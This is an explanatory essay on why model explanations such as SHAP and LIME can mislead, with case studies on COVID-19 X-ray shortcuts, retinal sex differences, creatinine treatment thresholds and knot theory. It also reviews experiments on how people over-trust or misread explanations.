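A pattern that passes one test with 80% accuracy is still more likely to be an artefact than real, because there were so many artefacts to begin with. If the 260 patterns that passed are given a second, independent test with the same pass rates, 64 real patterns and 36 artefacts remain, so the probability that a remaining pattern is real rises to 64%. If a pattern fails the first test, the probability that it is real falls from 10% to about 3%.

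An artefact that passes the first test is usually more likely than other artefacts to pass the second, but the second calculation assumes it isn't. Suppose the 180 artefacts that passed the first test have a 60% chance of passing the second, instead of 20%. Then 108 of them pass alongside the 64 real patterns, and the probability that a pattern passing both tests is real reaches only 37%. If the second test always gives the same result as the first, the probability stays at 31% however many times you run it.

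Tests of one model are seldom independent. Two runs of SHAP share a method and usually a baseline. Even different methods, such as interventional SHAP and a counterfactual edit, may both give the model applicants whose credit lines contradict their credit history, so an oddity in how the model handles such applicants can affect both results. Retrained models share the same records, including any errors in them. The person who chooses the tests often chose the pattern too. A second test is most useful when it would probably expose an artefact that the first could have missed. After a SHAP chart, the officer would therefore learn more by comparing real applicants who differ mainly in their credit lines than by running SHAP again.

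## How can you test whether the pattern holds in the world?

The tests so far show how a model's prediction changes when an application form is edited, but not what happens when a person closes a credit line. Even if every accurate model the bank trained had predicted a lower risk for Alice with one credit line instead of three, those results wouldn't support the loan officer in telling customers that closing a credit line will make them safer borrowers.

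To forecast defaults, the officer only needs customers with several credit lines to keep defaulting more often than others. But to give advice, she needs evidence that closing a credit line changes the risk of default, which is much harder to get. People often treat an attribution as evidence for this causal claim, when at best it supports the forecast.

### Why an attribution is not a causal effect

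Imagine that customers with irregular incomes open extra credit lines to get through lean months, and that they also default more often. The credit lines themselves do no harm. The bank records credit lines but not how regular a customer's income is, so it never sees the two middle columns of this invented table:

| Customers | Irregular income | Regular income | Default rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
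| 1,000 with several credit lines | 800, of whom 30% default | 200, of whom 10% default | 26% |
| 1,000 with one credit line | 200, of whom 30% default | 800, of whom 10% default | 14% |

Income is a confounder here, an outside factor that affects both a feature and the outcome, and so links them. A good model given only the number of credit lines will predict 26% for a customer with several and 14% for a customer with one. Against the average of 20%, having several lines gets a Shapley value of +6 points. Changing several lines to one in a counterfactual lowers the prediction by 12 points. Both figures describe the model correctly, but a customer who closes a credit line still has the same income and risk.

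The name "interventional" makes this mistake easier to make. Calculating an interventional Shapley value changes only numbers in the model's input, not anything in the customer's life.

Attributions also depend on which columns the bank recorded. If the bank added a column for regularity of income, a good model would stop using credit lines and their attribution score would fall to zero, even though borrowers had not changed.

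### Start by counting

The easiest check is to tabulate the raw records, counting how many customers have several credit lines and how many of those customers defaulted. The count can show that a pattern is based on only a few people, or on nobody, as with the flat stretch of the pneumonia model's heart-rate curve. The officer should then split the table by anything that might explain the link. If the table shows no link, the model could still be right, because a suppressor improves the prediction even though it has no link with the outcome.

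Checking how the records came to exist takes little more work, and three faults are worth looking for. One is selection. Suppose 400 people apply for loans, and having a steady job is unrelated to having a good credit history, with 100 people in each of the four combinations. The bank lends to anyone with at least one of the two advantages. Half of the 200 borrowers with a steady job have a good credit history, compared with all 100 borrowers without a steady job. The bank's lending rule has therefore created a link between steady jobs and worse credit histories in its loan records.

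Another fault is leakage, where a feature contains information that would not be available when the model makes its prediction. The number of reminder letters sent to a customer would predict default very well, but the bank sends them after the customer stops paying. The third is treatment given because someone is at high risk, as in the doctors' account of the asthma rule.

### Chest X-rays from another hospital

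Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, put together a training set like the ones those groups had used. Counting its images by source and diagnosis gives a very simple table:

| Source | With COVID-19 | Without COVID-19 |
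|---|---|---|
| Figures in scientific papers and images from websites | 408 | 0 |
| One American hospital | 0 | 112,120 |

When all the images showing a disease come from one source and all the images without it come from another, any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering on the film, predicts the diagnosis perfectly. Accuracy on held-out images from the same collection therefore can't show whether a network recognises the disease or the source.

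Data from another place can help to separate a real pattern from an artefact. Ng, Masarone and colleagues (2023) warn in *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery* that machine learning may find an answer that holds for one group of patients but not for others. DeGrave and colleagues tested their networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, 1,596 with COVID-19 and 96,270 without, and the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Networks trained on the Spanish images also performed well on Spanish images but poorly on the original collection, even though the Spanish images all came from one region.

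A drop like this can have causes other than an artefact, and the researchers tested some of these. To check whether the network was too complex, they tried two simpler models, which did no better at the new hospitals. The label "COVID-19" may also have meant different things in the two collections, because images in scientific papers are more likely to show visible signs of the disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

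Heat maps suggested that the networks sometimes used the lungs, but often also the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows, and the edges of the image. But as the watermark experiments showed, such methods tend to highlight conspicuous marks anyway. The researchers therefore swapped the side markers between positive and negative images. A marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of negative images lowered them. The effect was significantly larger than that of swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the networks used how patients were positioned.

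They also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive, and the reverse. These networks altered the lungs in medically sensible ways, but also often added or removed side markers and changed the image borders. The classifiers' predictions reliably changed on the altered images. Because the networks made several alterations at once, this test doesn't show how much each one mattered. The marker swaps show that more clearly.

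The Spanish test was probably too easy for the networks. Some differences in positioning were the same in both collections, so a network could use them as a shortcut in Spain too. A network can also identify a patient's sex from an X-ray, so if men were more likely to test positive in both collections, it could gain accuracy without detecting disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That follows if shortcuts explain all of the lost half and some of what was left. The researchers have good evidence for both, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts.

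A reassuring heat map would not have shown that the pattern was real either. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a system by Bassi and Attux whose heat maps matched the areas radiologists had marked as potentially important. Their experiments still pointed to a bias in the database.

### What differs between men's and women's eyes

The X-ray networks did worse than expected in new places. Predictions from photographs of the retina, the back of the eye, remained accurate in new groups of patients, but it was hard to find out what explained them. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) describes networks trained on photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks could tell men's eyes from women's with an AUC of 0.97 in two separate groups of test patients,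 one mostly white and British, the other mostly Hispanic and American. Eye doctors can't do this, so the photographs evidently contain a difference that doctors had overlooked.

The researchers made heat maps and showed them to eye doctors who did not know what each network was predicting. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the maps came from smaller, weaker networks trained separately for the purpose, so they do not describe the network that scored 0.97. They also show only a location, and optic discs can differ in size, colour, outline and other features.

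In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) turned the vague hint into testable claims. They trained their own network on 3,306 photographs. Its AUC was only 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets, but the same network trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. They then studied the original network's heat maps. They also studied photographs that a program had altered to get the strongest possible "male" or "female" classification from the network. The "male" versions gained thick tubes resembling blood vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges.

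The heat maps partly relied on guided backpropagation, which failed the original randomised-network control. That would be a serious flaw if the researchers had treated the maps as findings, but they used them only as a source of ideas. They wrote down 14 specific hypotheses, such as "the optic disc is larger in men", and measured each feature in 100 new photographs. Then they measured the features that had passed again in another 400, with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests. In the table, an effect of 1 means that the male and female averages differ by one standard deviation:

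| Measurement | Effect in 100 photographs | Effect in 400 photographs | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Number of junctions between vessels | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Vessel coverage, upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Darkness of the ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
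| Vessel coverage, whole retina | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Radius of the vessel-free central zone | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Vessel coverage, lower outer quarter | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |

Five of the 14 hypotheses survived. The three about the optic disc itself all failed, brightness and edge sharpness in the first round and area in the second. The heat maps had highlighted roughly the right place, but the confirmed difference is in the ring around the disc.

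Every effect shrank in the second round, and the small size of the first sample explains much of this. With about 50 photographs of each sex, the standard error of an effect is roughly √(2/50) = 0.2. The p-values suggest a one-sided test, so a feature needed an effect of about 0.33 to pass. All five confirmed effects were smaller than that in the larger sample. A real difference of 0.25 could pass the first round only if chance exaggerated it, so the first estimates were bound to be too high. Anyone who had stopped after 100 photographs would have reported four false or unsupported differences and greatly overstated the other five.

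Even a count of five is generous, because branches, junctions and total length all measure the same network of vessels, and two of the corrected p-values (0.045 and 0.048) only just passed. Some patients also seem to have contributed more than one photograph, which makes the p-values from a standard test slightly too low. The paper also contains a reporting error. Nine features passed the first round according to the text, but ten did according to the results table, and vessel coverage around the centre of the retina never got its second test.

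Still, the confirmed features seem to carry usable information. Delavari and colleagues asked 26 eye doctors to pick the man's eye from pairs of photographs, and the doctors were right 51.6% of the time. After about 15 minutes of training on the new features, they were right 65.9% of the time, and 31 people with no medical experience of such photographs did equally well. The training included 50 practice pairs with feedback, so participants may also have picked up other cues. The study doesn't show whether the network used the confirmed features, because it could have used other differences between the eyes.

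### Decide what to hold constant

The eye study needed only a reliable difference, because nobody proposes to change patients' blood vessels. For a causal claim, the next step is to draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In the bank example, arrows run from irregular income to both credit lines and default. If no arrow runs from credit lines to default, closing a credit line won't change the risk of default.

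Suppose the bank now finds out how regular each customer's income is. It can compare customers within each income group and then average the groups, giving each its share of all customers:

P(default, if everyone had k credit lines) = Σ P(default, given k lines and income z) × P(z)

where the sum runs over the kinds of income z. Half of all the customers in the example have irregular incomes. The estimate for several credit lines is therefore 30% × ½ + 10% × ½ = 20%, and it is the same for one credit line. The gap of 12 points has vanished.

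This works only if z includes every confounder, which no calculation on the records can guarantee. Holding more variables constant can also introduce bias. In the selection example, looking only at approved applicants created a link between jobs and credit histories that did not exist among applicants as a whole. It is also risky to hold constant a variable on the path from cause to outcome. If asthma leads to prompt care and prompt care saves lives, comparing patients who received the same care removes the part of asthma's effect that works through care. Removing it makes sense when studying how asthma affects the lungs, but not when asking who dies in hospital. An attribution method doesn't use the diagram, so it can't show which variables to hold constant.

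*Artificial intelligence-driven multiple sclerosis diagnosis using genomic and medical imaging data* warns that genetic and molecular data are especially prone to confounding and biased selection because they contain so many measurements. It recommends causal diagrams and matching, which means comparing people who are alike in other respects. The group behind the eye study later used matching too. Centre for Brain Health's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention* describes 2,967 photographs from people with diabetic eye disease, with men and women matched for age, ethnicity, disease severity and blood sugar. A network trained on these photographs can't tell the sexes apart by a difference in disease severity, for example, but matching removes only the differences that researchers recorded.

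### Death rates that change at round numbers

*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) returned to the pneumonia records with a GAM and found more oddly shaped risk curves. One was for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Patients with more than 5 mg/dL had a lower risk of death than those with somewhat less, though higher creatinine should mean more danger. The researchers suspected that doctors start or step up treatment when a reading passes a memorable number.

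As an invented example of how this could happen, suppose the risk of death without treatment is 5 percentage points for every mg/dL of creatinine, so 10% at 2 and 20% at 4, and treatment brings it to 12% at any level. If doctors treat everyone from 4 upwards, recorded risk climbs to almost 20% and then drops suddenly to 12%, so a patient at 3.9 is in more danger than one at 6. Treatment lowers the risk for anyone above 2.4, where the untreated risk reaches 12%, so patients between 2.4 and 4 run an avoidable risk. If doctors follow the rule only loosely, the drop becomes a hump. Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight such situations and obtained both shapes.

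They also wrote a program to search risk curves for these shapes. For each sudden step, it compares how well the curve fits the recorded deaths with the step and with a sloping line in its place. It repeats the analysis on resampled patients to identify steps based on too few patients.

To test whether the patterns would appear in other patients, the researchers fitted the same kind of model to three sets of intensive-care records from a hospital in Boston, the newest of which covers 76,540 hospital stays. The hump in the creatinine curve reappeared. In the newest records, the risk peaked at about 3.5 mg/dL, close to its peak in the pneumonia data from the 1980s. Two widely used scores for the severity of illness also have a cut-off at 3.5.

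That agreement helps to answer the objection that the peak only reflects which patients were studied. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* argues that a published threshold often marks little more than the middle of the group studied. Such a threshold should move when the patients change, whereas a rule that doctors remember should stay where it is. The peak hardly moved between pneumonia patients on ordinary wards and patients in intensive care, though the two groups are quite different.

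Other patterns faded over time. In the oldest intensive-care records, risk rose steeply as urea, another waste product, went from 20 to 35 mg/dL, but the rise was much smaller in later records. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 also became smoother, while one at 80 remained. Lengerich and colleagues attribute these changes to better medical practice, which is plausible, but the hospital and its patients may also have changed in other ways.

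The most direct evidence comes from treatment records, which the pneumonia data lacked. The risk of death falls once blood sodium exceeds 150 mEq/L, which is also where doctors give more water and electrolytes. For creatinine, the use of a continuous form of dialysis rises sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6 mg/dL. This only partly matches the risk of death, which is highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL, above the level where treatment first rises.

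The treatment records don't prove that treatment thresholds cause the odd shapes. The paper describes the records as validating the idea, but it also says that definitive causal links will require prospective studies, which follow patients forward from a planned starting point. The more cautious statement is right, because something other than a threshold could produce a similar hump. People on long-term dialysis, for example, can have very high creatinine without being acutely ill, and might enter intensive care for less deadly reasons. Comparing patients just below and just above a cut-off would be a stronger test, since someone with a reading of 2.9 should be much like someone with 3.1 in every respect except treatment.

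### Experiments and proofs

An experiment removes the need to list every confounder. The bank could take customers with several credit lines, offer a randomly chosen half of them a reward for closing one, and then compare defaults in the two halves. Because the offer is random, irregular incomes should be about equally common in both. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in defaults from 26% to 22%, the bank would need about 1,800 customers in each half, and more if many ignored the offer. It would also have to wait until the loans had run for a while.

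A pattern needs testing even when there is a convincing mechanism to explain it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments about whether explanations can lead to discoveries, including two medical examples of plausible theories that failed. Doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs to prevent irregular heartbeats, but the drugs increased deaths from irregular heartbeats. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they thought this would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

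In mathematics, a proof can settle every case at once, which no experiment can do. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) used attributions to study knots, which mathematicians treat as closed loops in space. Knots have algebraic properties, such as a whole number called the signature, and most also have geometric ones, such as the volume of the space around the knot under a special way of measuring distance. The researchers suspected an undiscovered link between the two kinds of property.

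They trained a network to predict the signature from a long list of geometric measurements. It was right for 78% of new knots, compared with 25% for a simple baseline, so the measurements had to be linked to the signature in some way. To find the link, they scored each measurement by how much small changes in it affected the network's error, averaged over many knots. The three measurements that stood out all describe the cusp, the region close to the knot itself, whose boundary is shaped like the surface of a doughnut. A new network given only those three did just as well as the first, which confirmed that they were enough for the prediction.

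The mathematicians then worked out what the three numbers had in common. Two of them make up a complex number μ, which describes a trip round the doughnut the short way, and the third, λ, describes a trip the long way. From these they defined a new quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. A straight-line model based on the slope alone also reached 78%. They conjectured that for every knot of this kind

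|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

for some fixed numbers c₁ and c₂. In words, twice the signature never strays far from the slope, though it may stray further when the volume is large.

The conjecture is false, even though it held in large samples, including about 1.7 million knots from a catalogue and about a million random ones. The researchers tried to break it by building 35,870 unusual knots from repeated braids, and some of these violated the inequality. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes this as a stress test. It was a much harder test than checking more random knots, because even an enormous random sample can contain almost none of the cases where a rule fails.

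The scores from the first network had also ranked a measurement called the injectivity radius fairly high. It indicates how narrow the space around the knot gets at its tightest point. With its help, the researchers proved a corrected version:

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

If the radius is 0.1, dividing by its cube multiplies the permitted gap by 1,000, which is enough to allow for the knots that contradict the simpler version. The radius is rarely very small, even for knots with a large volume, which helps explain why the simpler version had looked right.

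*The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021) gives the full proof, which does not mention what any network computed. The theorem would still be true even if the attribution scores turned out to be unfaithful to the network. Davies and colleagues were equally careful with another conjecture in their paper, about the symmetries of permutations. They still called it a conjecture after it held in all of the roughly 3 million cases they could check exhaustively.

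### How far the first readings had to change

| Case | First reading | Deciding test | Later reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | The network detects COVID-19 | Other hospitals, then swapped markers | It relies largely on differences between image sources |
| Eyes | Men's optic discs look different | Measurements in two new sets of photographs | Men have slightly more extensive vessels and a darker ring around the disc |
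| Creatinine | Very high levels lower the risk of death | New patients and treatment records; no experiment | Treatment probably lowers the risk |
| Knots | Slope and volume limit the signature | Purpose-built counterexamples, then a proof | The limit also depends on the injectivity radius |

The first interpretation changed in all four cases. These cases can't show how often surprising explanations mislead, because people retell such cases for their twists. The size of the change varied a good deal. For knots, the attribution had picked out useful quantities from the start, but the formula people built on them was wrong. For eyes, it had identified the right general area, but most of the specific ideas it inspired failed. The X-ray networks had learned a real regularity in their images, but it was useless for diagnosis.

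The easiest useful check also differed. For the X-rays, a two-line table of sources would have shown a possible problem before anyone trained a network. No table could have done this for the eyes, because researchers needed the heat maps and altered photographs to get an idea of what to measure. For creatinine, counting deaths at each level would only have shown the same hump again, and researchers needed treatment records to find a possible cause.

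## Do people question a surprising explanation or accept it?

In the X-ray, eye, creatinine and knot cases, somebody kept testing after the first reading. Most people who see an explanation will not run experiments on it, so it matters which explanations they think to question. They may dismiss a true explanation because it surprises them, or accept a false one because it fits what they already believe or just because a tool produced it. The second mistake is called over-trust, which means relying on a model or an explanation more than its accuracy warrants.

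### What people keep and what they forget

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, tracked people's beliefs before, during and after they saw explanations. In one study, 607 laypeople played an investment game. In each round, a player read ten traits of a borrower, such as patience or competitiveness, and chose whether to keep 10 units of money or invest them. Investing returned 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise, so to earn the most on average, a player should invest whenever the chance of repayment is above one half.

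The players made ten decisions alone, 20 with a model's help, and then ten alone again, with the same borrowers as at the start. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw a LIME score for each trait. Nobody learned during the game whether a borrower had repaid. The table gives the effect of the LIME scores, over and above that of the predictions, on how strongly each trait influenced the players:

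| Trait | What LIME displayed | Change in influence while players saw the scores | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Lowers the predicted chance of repayment | +240% | +149% |
| Patience | Raises it | +95% | +59% |
| Agreeableness | Has almost no effect | −45% | No significant change |

At the start, the players relied most on agreeableness to judge borrowers, and the LIME scores contradicted this. Their beliefs about competitiveness and patience already leaned the same way as the scores. While the scores were on the screen, the players followed them on all three traits, even agreeableness. Once the scores were gone, the players kept what they had learned about competitiveness and patience but went back to judging borrowers by agreeableness.

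The explanations also made the players' decisions worse. Both groups chose correctly about 60% of the time at the start. With the model's help, players who saw only predictions reached 63.1%, while those who also saw explanations fell to 57.5%. Most of the harm came from decisions about very competitive borrowers whom the model expected to repay. Players who saw explanations overruled the model in 46.5% of these cases, compared with 21.2% for players who saw only predictions.

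The players were probably counting competitiveness twice. Suppose the average borrower has a 70% chance of repaying, and one borrower's competitiveness lowers that by 15 points while other traits raise it by 5. The prediction is 60%, so the player should invest. A player who sees the large negative bar and subtracts another 15 points gets 45% and keeps the money. This player has misused an explanation that may describe the model correctly.

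One contradicted trait is weak evidence for a general rule, especially since the players' strongest belief was also about agreeableness. Bauer and colleagues tested the asymmetry more directly with 153 German property experts. The experts used sliders to state how much three features raised or lowered a flat's price, in euros per square metre: a balcony, its location in Frankfurt or Cologne, and the share of Green voters in the district. They then priced eight flats without help, with a model's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP values, and afterwards set the sliders again.

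Experts who had no help moved their sliders by €166 on average, which shows how much such judgements vary anyway. Those who saw only predictions moved them by €165, and those who also saw SHAP values moved them by €299. So the explanations changed what experts believed about flats, but the predictions alone did not.

To see which explanations had the most influence, the researchers treated each final belief as a mixture:

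final belief = a × earlier belief + (1 − a) × explanation

They then estimated the two weights separately. The explanation had a weight of 0.30 when the SHAP value and the expert's earlier belief had opposite signs, and 0.47 when the signs agreed. Other things being equal, a SHAP value of +€652, the figure for a district with many Green voters, would raise a belief it contradicted by about €200 and one it confirmed by about €310.

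When the experts held a belief with high confidence, they gave a contradicting explanation a weight of 0.15 and a confirming one a weight of 0.45, three times as much. For less confident beliefs, the researchers found no significant asymmetry. They conclude that the pattern is confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports what one already thinks. The overall asymmetry is well supported, but its dependence on confidence is less certain, because there were only 222 confident beliefs and the asymmetries in the two groups differ by about 1.6 standard errors, which could be due to chance.

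The experts also applied their new beliefs to a city the explanations had not covered. At the end, each priced a flat without help in Chemnitz, an eastern German city with a very different housing market. Experts who had earlier seen explanations gave average prices of €3,140 where few people voted Green and €6,092 where many did. Those who had earlier worked without help gave €4,752 and €5,231. The first group's gap was more than twice the gap of about €1,265 that the explanations had shown between such districts in Frankfurt and Cologne. These experts had treated a statement about one model as a fact about flats in general, although their prices were no less accurate overall than the other group's.

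Psychologists use the related term belief bias for judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, many people accept the argument that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. They accept it because the conclusion is true, although the same reasoning would prove that cows are flowers, since cows need water too. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) connects this habit with model explanations. If people rate a heat map by whether it highlights something sensible, a method that always highlights sensible things will get good ratings whatever the model does.

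### How much doubt a surprise deserves

It isn't always a mistake to doubt an explanation because it is surprising. Suppose an estate agent is 90% sure that a balcony raises the price of a flat, and that a tool reports the right direction 80% of the time. If the tool reports that a balcony raises the price, the agent's confidence should become

(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 97%

If the tool reports that a balcony lowers the price, it should become

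(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 69%

In the second case, the agent should still think that the tool is probably wrong. But the agent's confidence should fall by 21 points, whereas a confirming report should raise it by only 7. So the surprising report is more likely to be false than the confirming one, but it should change the agent's mind more.

Bauer and colleagues call the experts' asymmetry a departure from Bayes' rule, the formula behind this calculation. That is right if the experts knew how reliable the explanations were. If they were unsure, an explanation that contradicted their long experience was also a reason to trust the tool less, and some of the asymmetry could be sensible. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because the experts had no way to check a SHAP value. It would clearly be unreasonable for someone who could check a surprising explanation to discount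 it without doing so.

### Explanations that people barely read

People have to read an explanation before it can surprise them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare ways of presenting explanations and found that many participants hardly looked at them. The 283 people in their analysis predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. In each of 15 cases, a participant made a choice, saw the model's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation. The others saw which facts had most influenced the suggestion, presented as a bar chart, a text or highlights in the data table.

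The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the explanations, and 87% of participants who passed an ordinary attention check missed it. The researchers concede that they hid it too well. It was also in the easiest case, where the model agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. Across all cases, participants spent about half as long on their final decision when the model agreed with them as when it disagreed.

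An unexpected answer made people slow down here, not an unexpected reason. But a model can give the expected answer for a bizarre reason, as a network would if it recognised a horse by the photographer's watermark. Users are least likely to read the explanation in that situation.

When the model disagreed with their first choice, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time when the model was right and 34% when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%. But the researchers had set the model's accuracy at 73%, so participants would have done about as well by copying every suggestion.

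Text explanations multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 compared with no explanation, and bar charts by about 4.9. For people with no experience of AI, this was mostly persuasion, since with text explanations they switched almost as often when the model was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). People with AI experience did better with the same texts, switching 36.9% of the time when the model was wrong and 51.1% when it was right. The formats can't be compared cleanly because the text and bar-chart groups came from a later round with a different model. In the earlier round, the researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance and created explanations to match.

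### A warning on the screen

People can also see an odd explanation and accept the model's advice anyway. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with sudden breathing failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Each clinician diagnosed two patients alone, three with a reasonably accurate model, and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

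About half the clinicians also saw heat maps laid over the chest X-rays. For the biased model in the example, the map highlighted bone, because low bone density is a sign of age. Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so the map displayed the fault fairly openly. The clinicians' accuracy without a model was 73%, and it changed as follows:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
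| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heat maps recovered 2.3 points (the table's figures are rounded). The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have helped somewhat or done slight harm. Even a 7.2-point gain would not have undone the damage.

The map correctly showed that something was wrong with the model, but many clinicians didn't act on it. Jabbour comments that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. Here, the clinician would have to work out that a coloured patch over the collarbone relates to age. Ignoring the patch is also less foolish than it sounds, because heat maps often highlight conspicuous but irrelevant things even when the model is sound.

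A smaller study also found that heat maps added little to a model's advice. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain scans were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% accurate with a model's predictions, and 88.5% accurate with SmoothGrad heat maps as well. The last increase was not statistically significant.

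### Trusting the tool

People who build models can also over-trust the tools used to explain them. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197 to learn whether two common tools helped people find problems that often arise in building and evaluating models. One was the SHAP software, and the other was a version of the GAM, the readable kind of model that exposed the asthma pattern. Jude (2020), in a summary of the study, reports that the data scientists tended to over-trust the tools. Using a model that people can read directly therefore doesn't rule out over-trust.

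To measure how much an explanation helps, experimenters need to compare it with a worthless one that looks the same. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, borrowed the idea of a placebo from medicine. They showed 796 online participants explanations from two models that predicted Airbnb prices, and asked which model would be more accurate in real use. One model had been trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. The test listings came from New York, so the model trained on New York listings was the right choice.

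Some participants saw SHAP scores, and some saw the workings of ridge or lasso regression, two kinds of simple linear model. The placebo group saw bar charts of random numbers in the same style. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for a dense version of the data, with 19 numeric features, and a sparse version with eight more, most of them categories:

| Explanation | Dense data | Sparse data |
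|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge regression | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso regression | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

On the sparse data, the placebo group, who saw random charts, were right 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suggest that they may have picked whichever model showed the smaller error on the example in front of them, which gave the right answer in six of the ten sparse examples. Without this group, SHAP's 69.5% would look like a gain of almost 20 points over guessing, but the real gain was about nine. Ridge regression, a type of model many people call readable, did 13.5 points worse than the random charts.

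The placebo tests people in the same way that the randomised-network control tests explanation methods. However, participants had to choose one of the two models, so anyone who recognised a chart as nonsense could not report it. The experiment therefore measures whether explanations were useful, not whether people believed them.

### When explanations improved judgement

As with SHAP on the sparse Airbnb data, an explanation helped in two experiments by von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025), but here the benefit came mainly from surprise. Experts made predictions in their own field and could hand any task over to a model. Those who first received an explanation of how the model generally worked became better at judging how well they could do the task themselves, so they delegated more often and more effectively.

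The improvement occurred mainly when experts learned from the explanation that the model's logic differed from their own, which made overconfident experts less sure of themselves. This is compatible with the earlier study by Bauer and colleagues, in which contradicting explanations had the least influence, because the two experiments measured different things. An agent can still believe that balconies matter a great deal and conclude that a model that weighs them differently might price this flat better. People may find it easier to doubt their own performance than to replace a belief. Delegating helps only when the model is good, and delegating to the biased models in the hospital study would have been harmful.

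The content of an explanation matters too. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people with a high-school education eight hard problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam. A language model had answered four of them correctly and four incorrectly, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the text the model had written while working towards the answer, a summary of that text, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. The gap in the last column is the difference between the two acceptance rates:

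| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Summary of the working | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full working | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw only answers. It was 43.9% with the one-sided argument, 43.6% with the summary, 41.9% with the full working and 40.9% with arguments for and against. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that explanations other than the two-sided kind raise false trust above the level without any explanation. Every kind of explanation also helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and the full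 working helped as much as the two-sided arguments did.

The table supports a narrower conclusion, that two-sided arguments led people to accept the fewest wrong answers and one-sided arguments the most. Even this is tentative, because each group judged about 100 wrong answers. The difference between two groups therefore has a standard error of about 7 points, and the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% is about the same size. Judgements by the same person also tend to resemble each other, which adds to the uncertainty.

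Participants' sense of having understood was an unreliable guide to whether they had judged an answer correctly. When they said the full working had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. With arguments, however, participants did better when they found them helpful. They judged 64.0% of the answers correctly when they found a two-sided argument helpful and 50.9% when they did not. For one-sided arguments, the figures were 59.6% and 50.0%.

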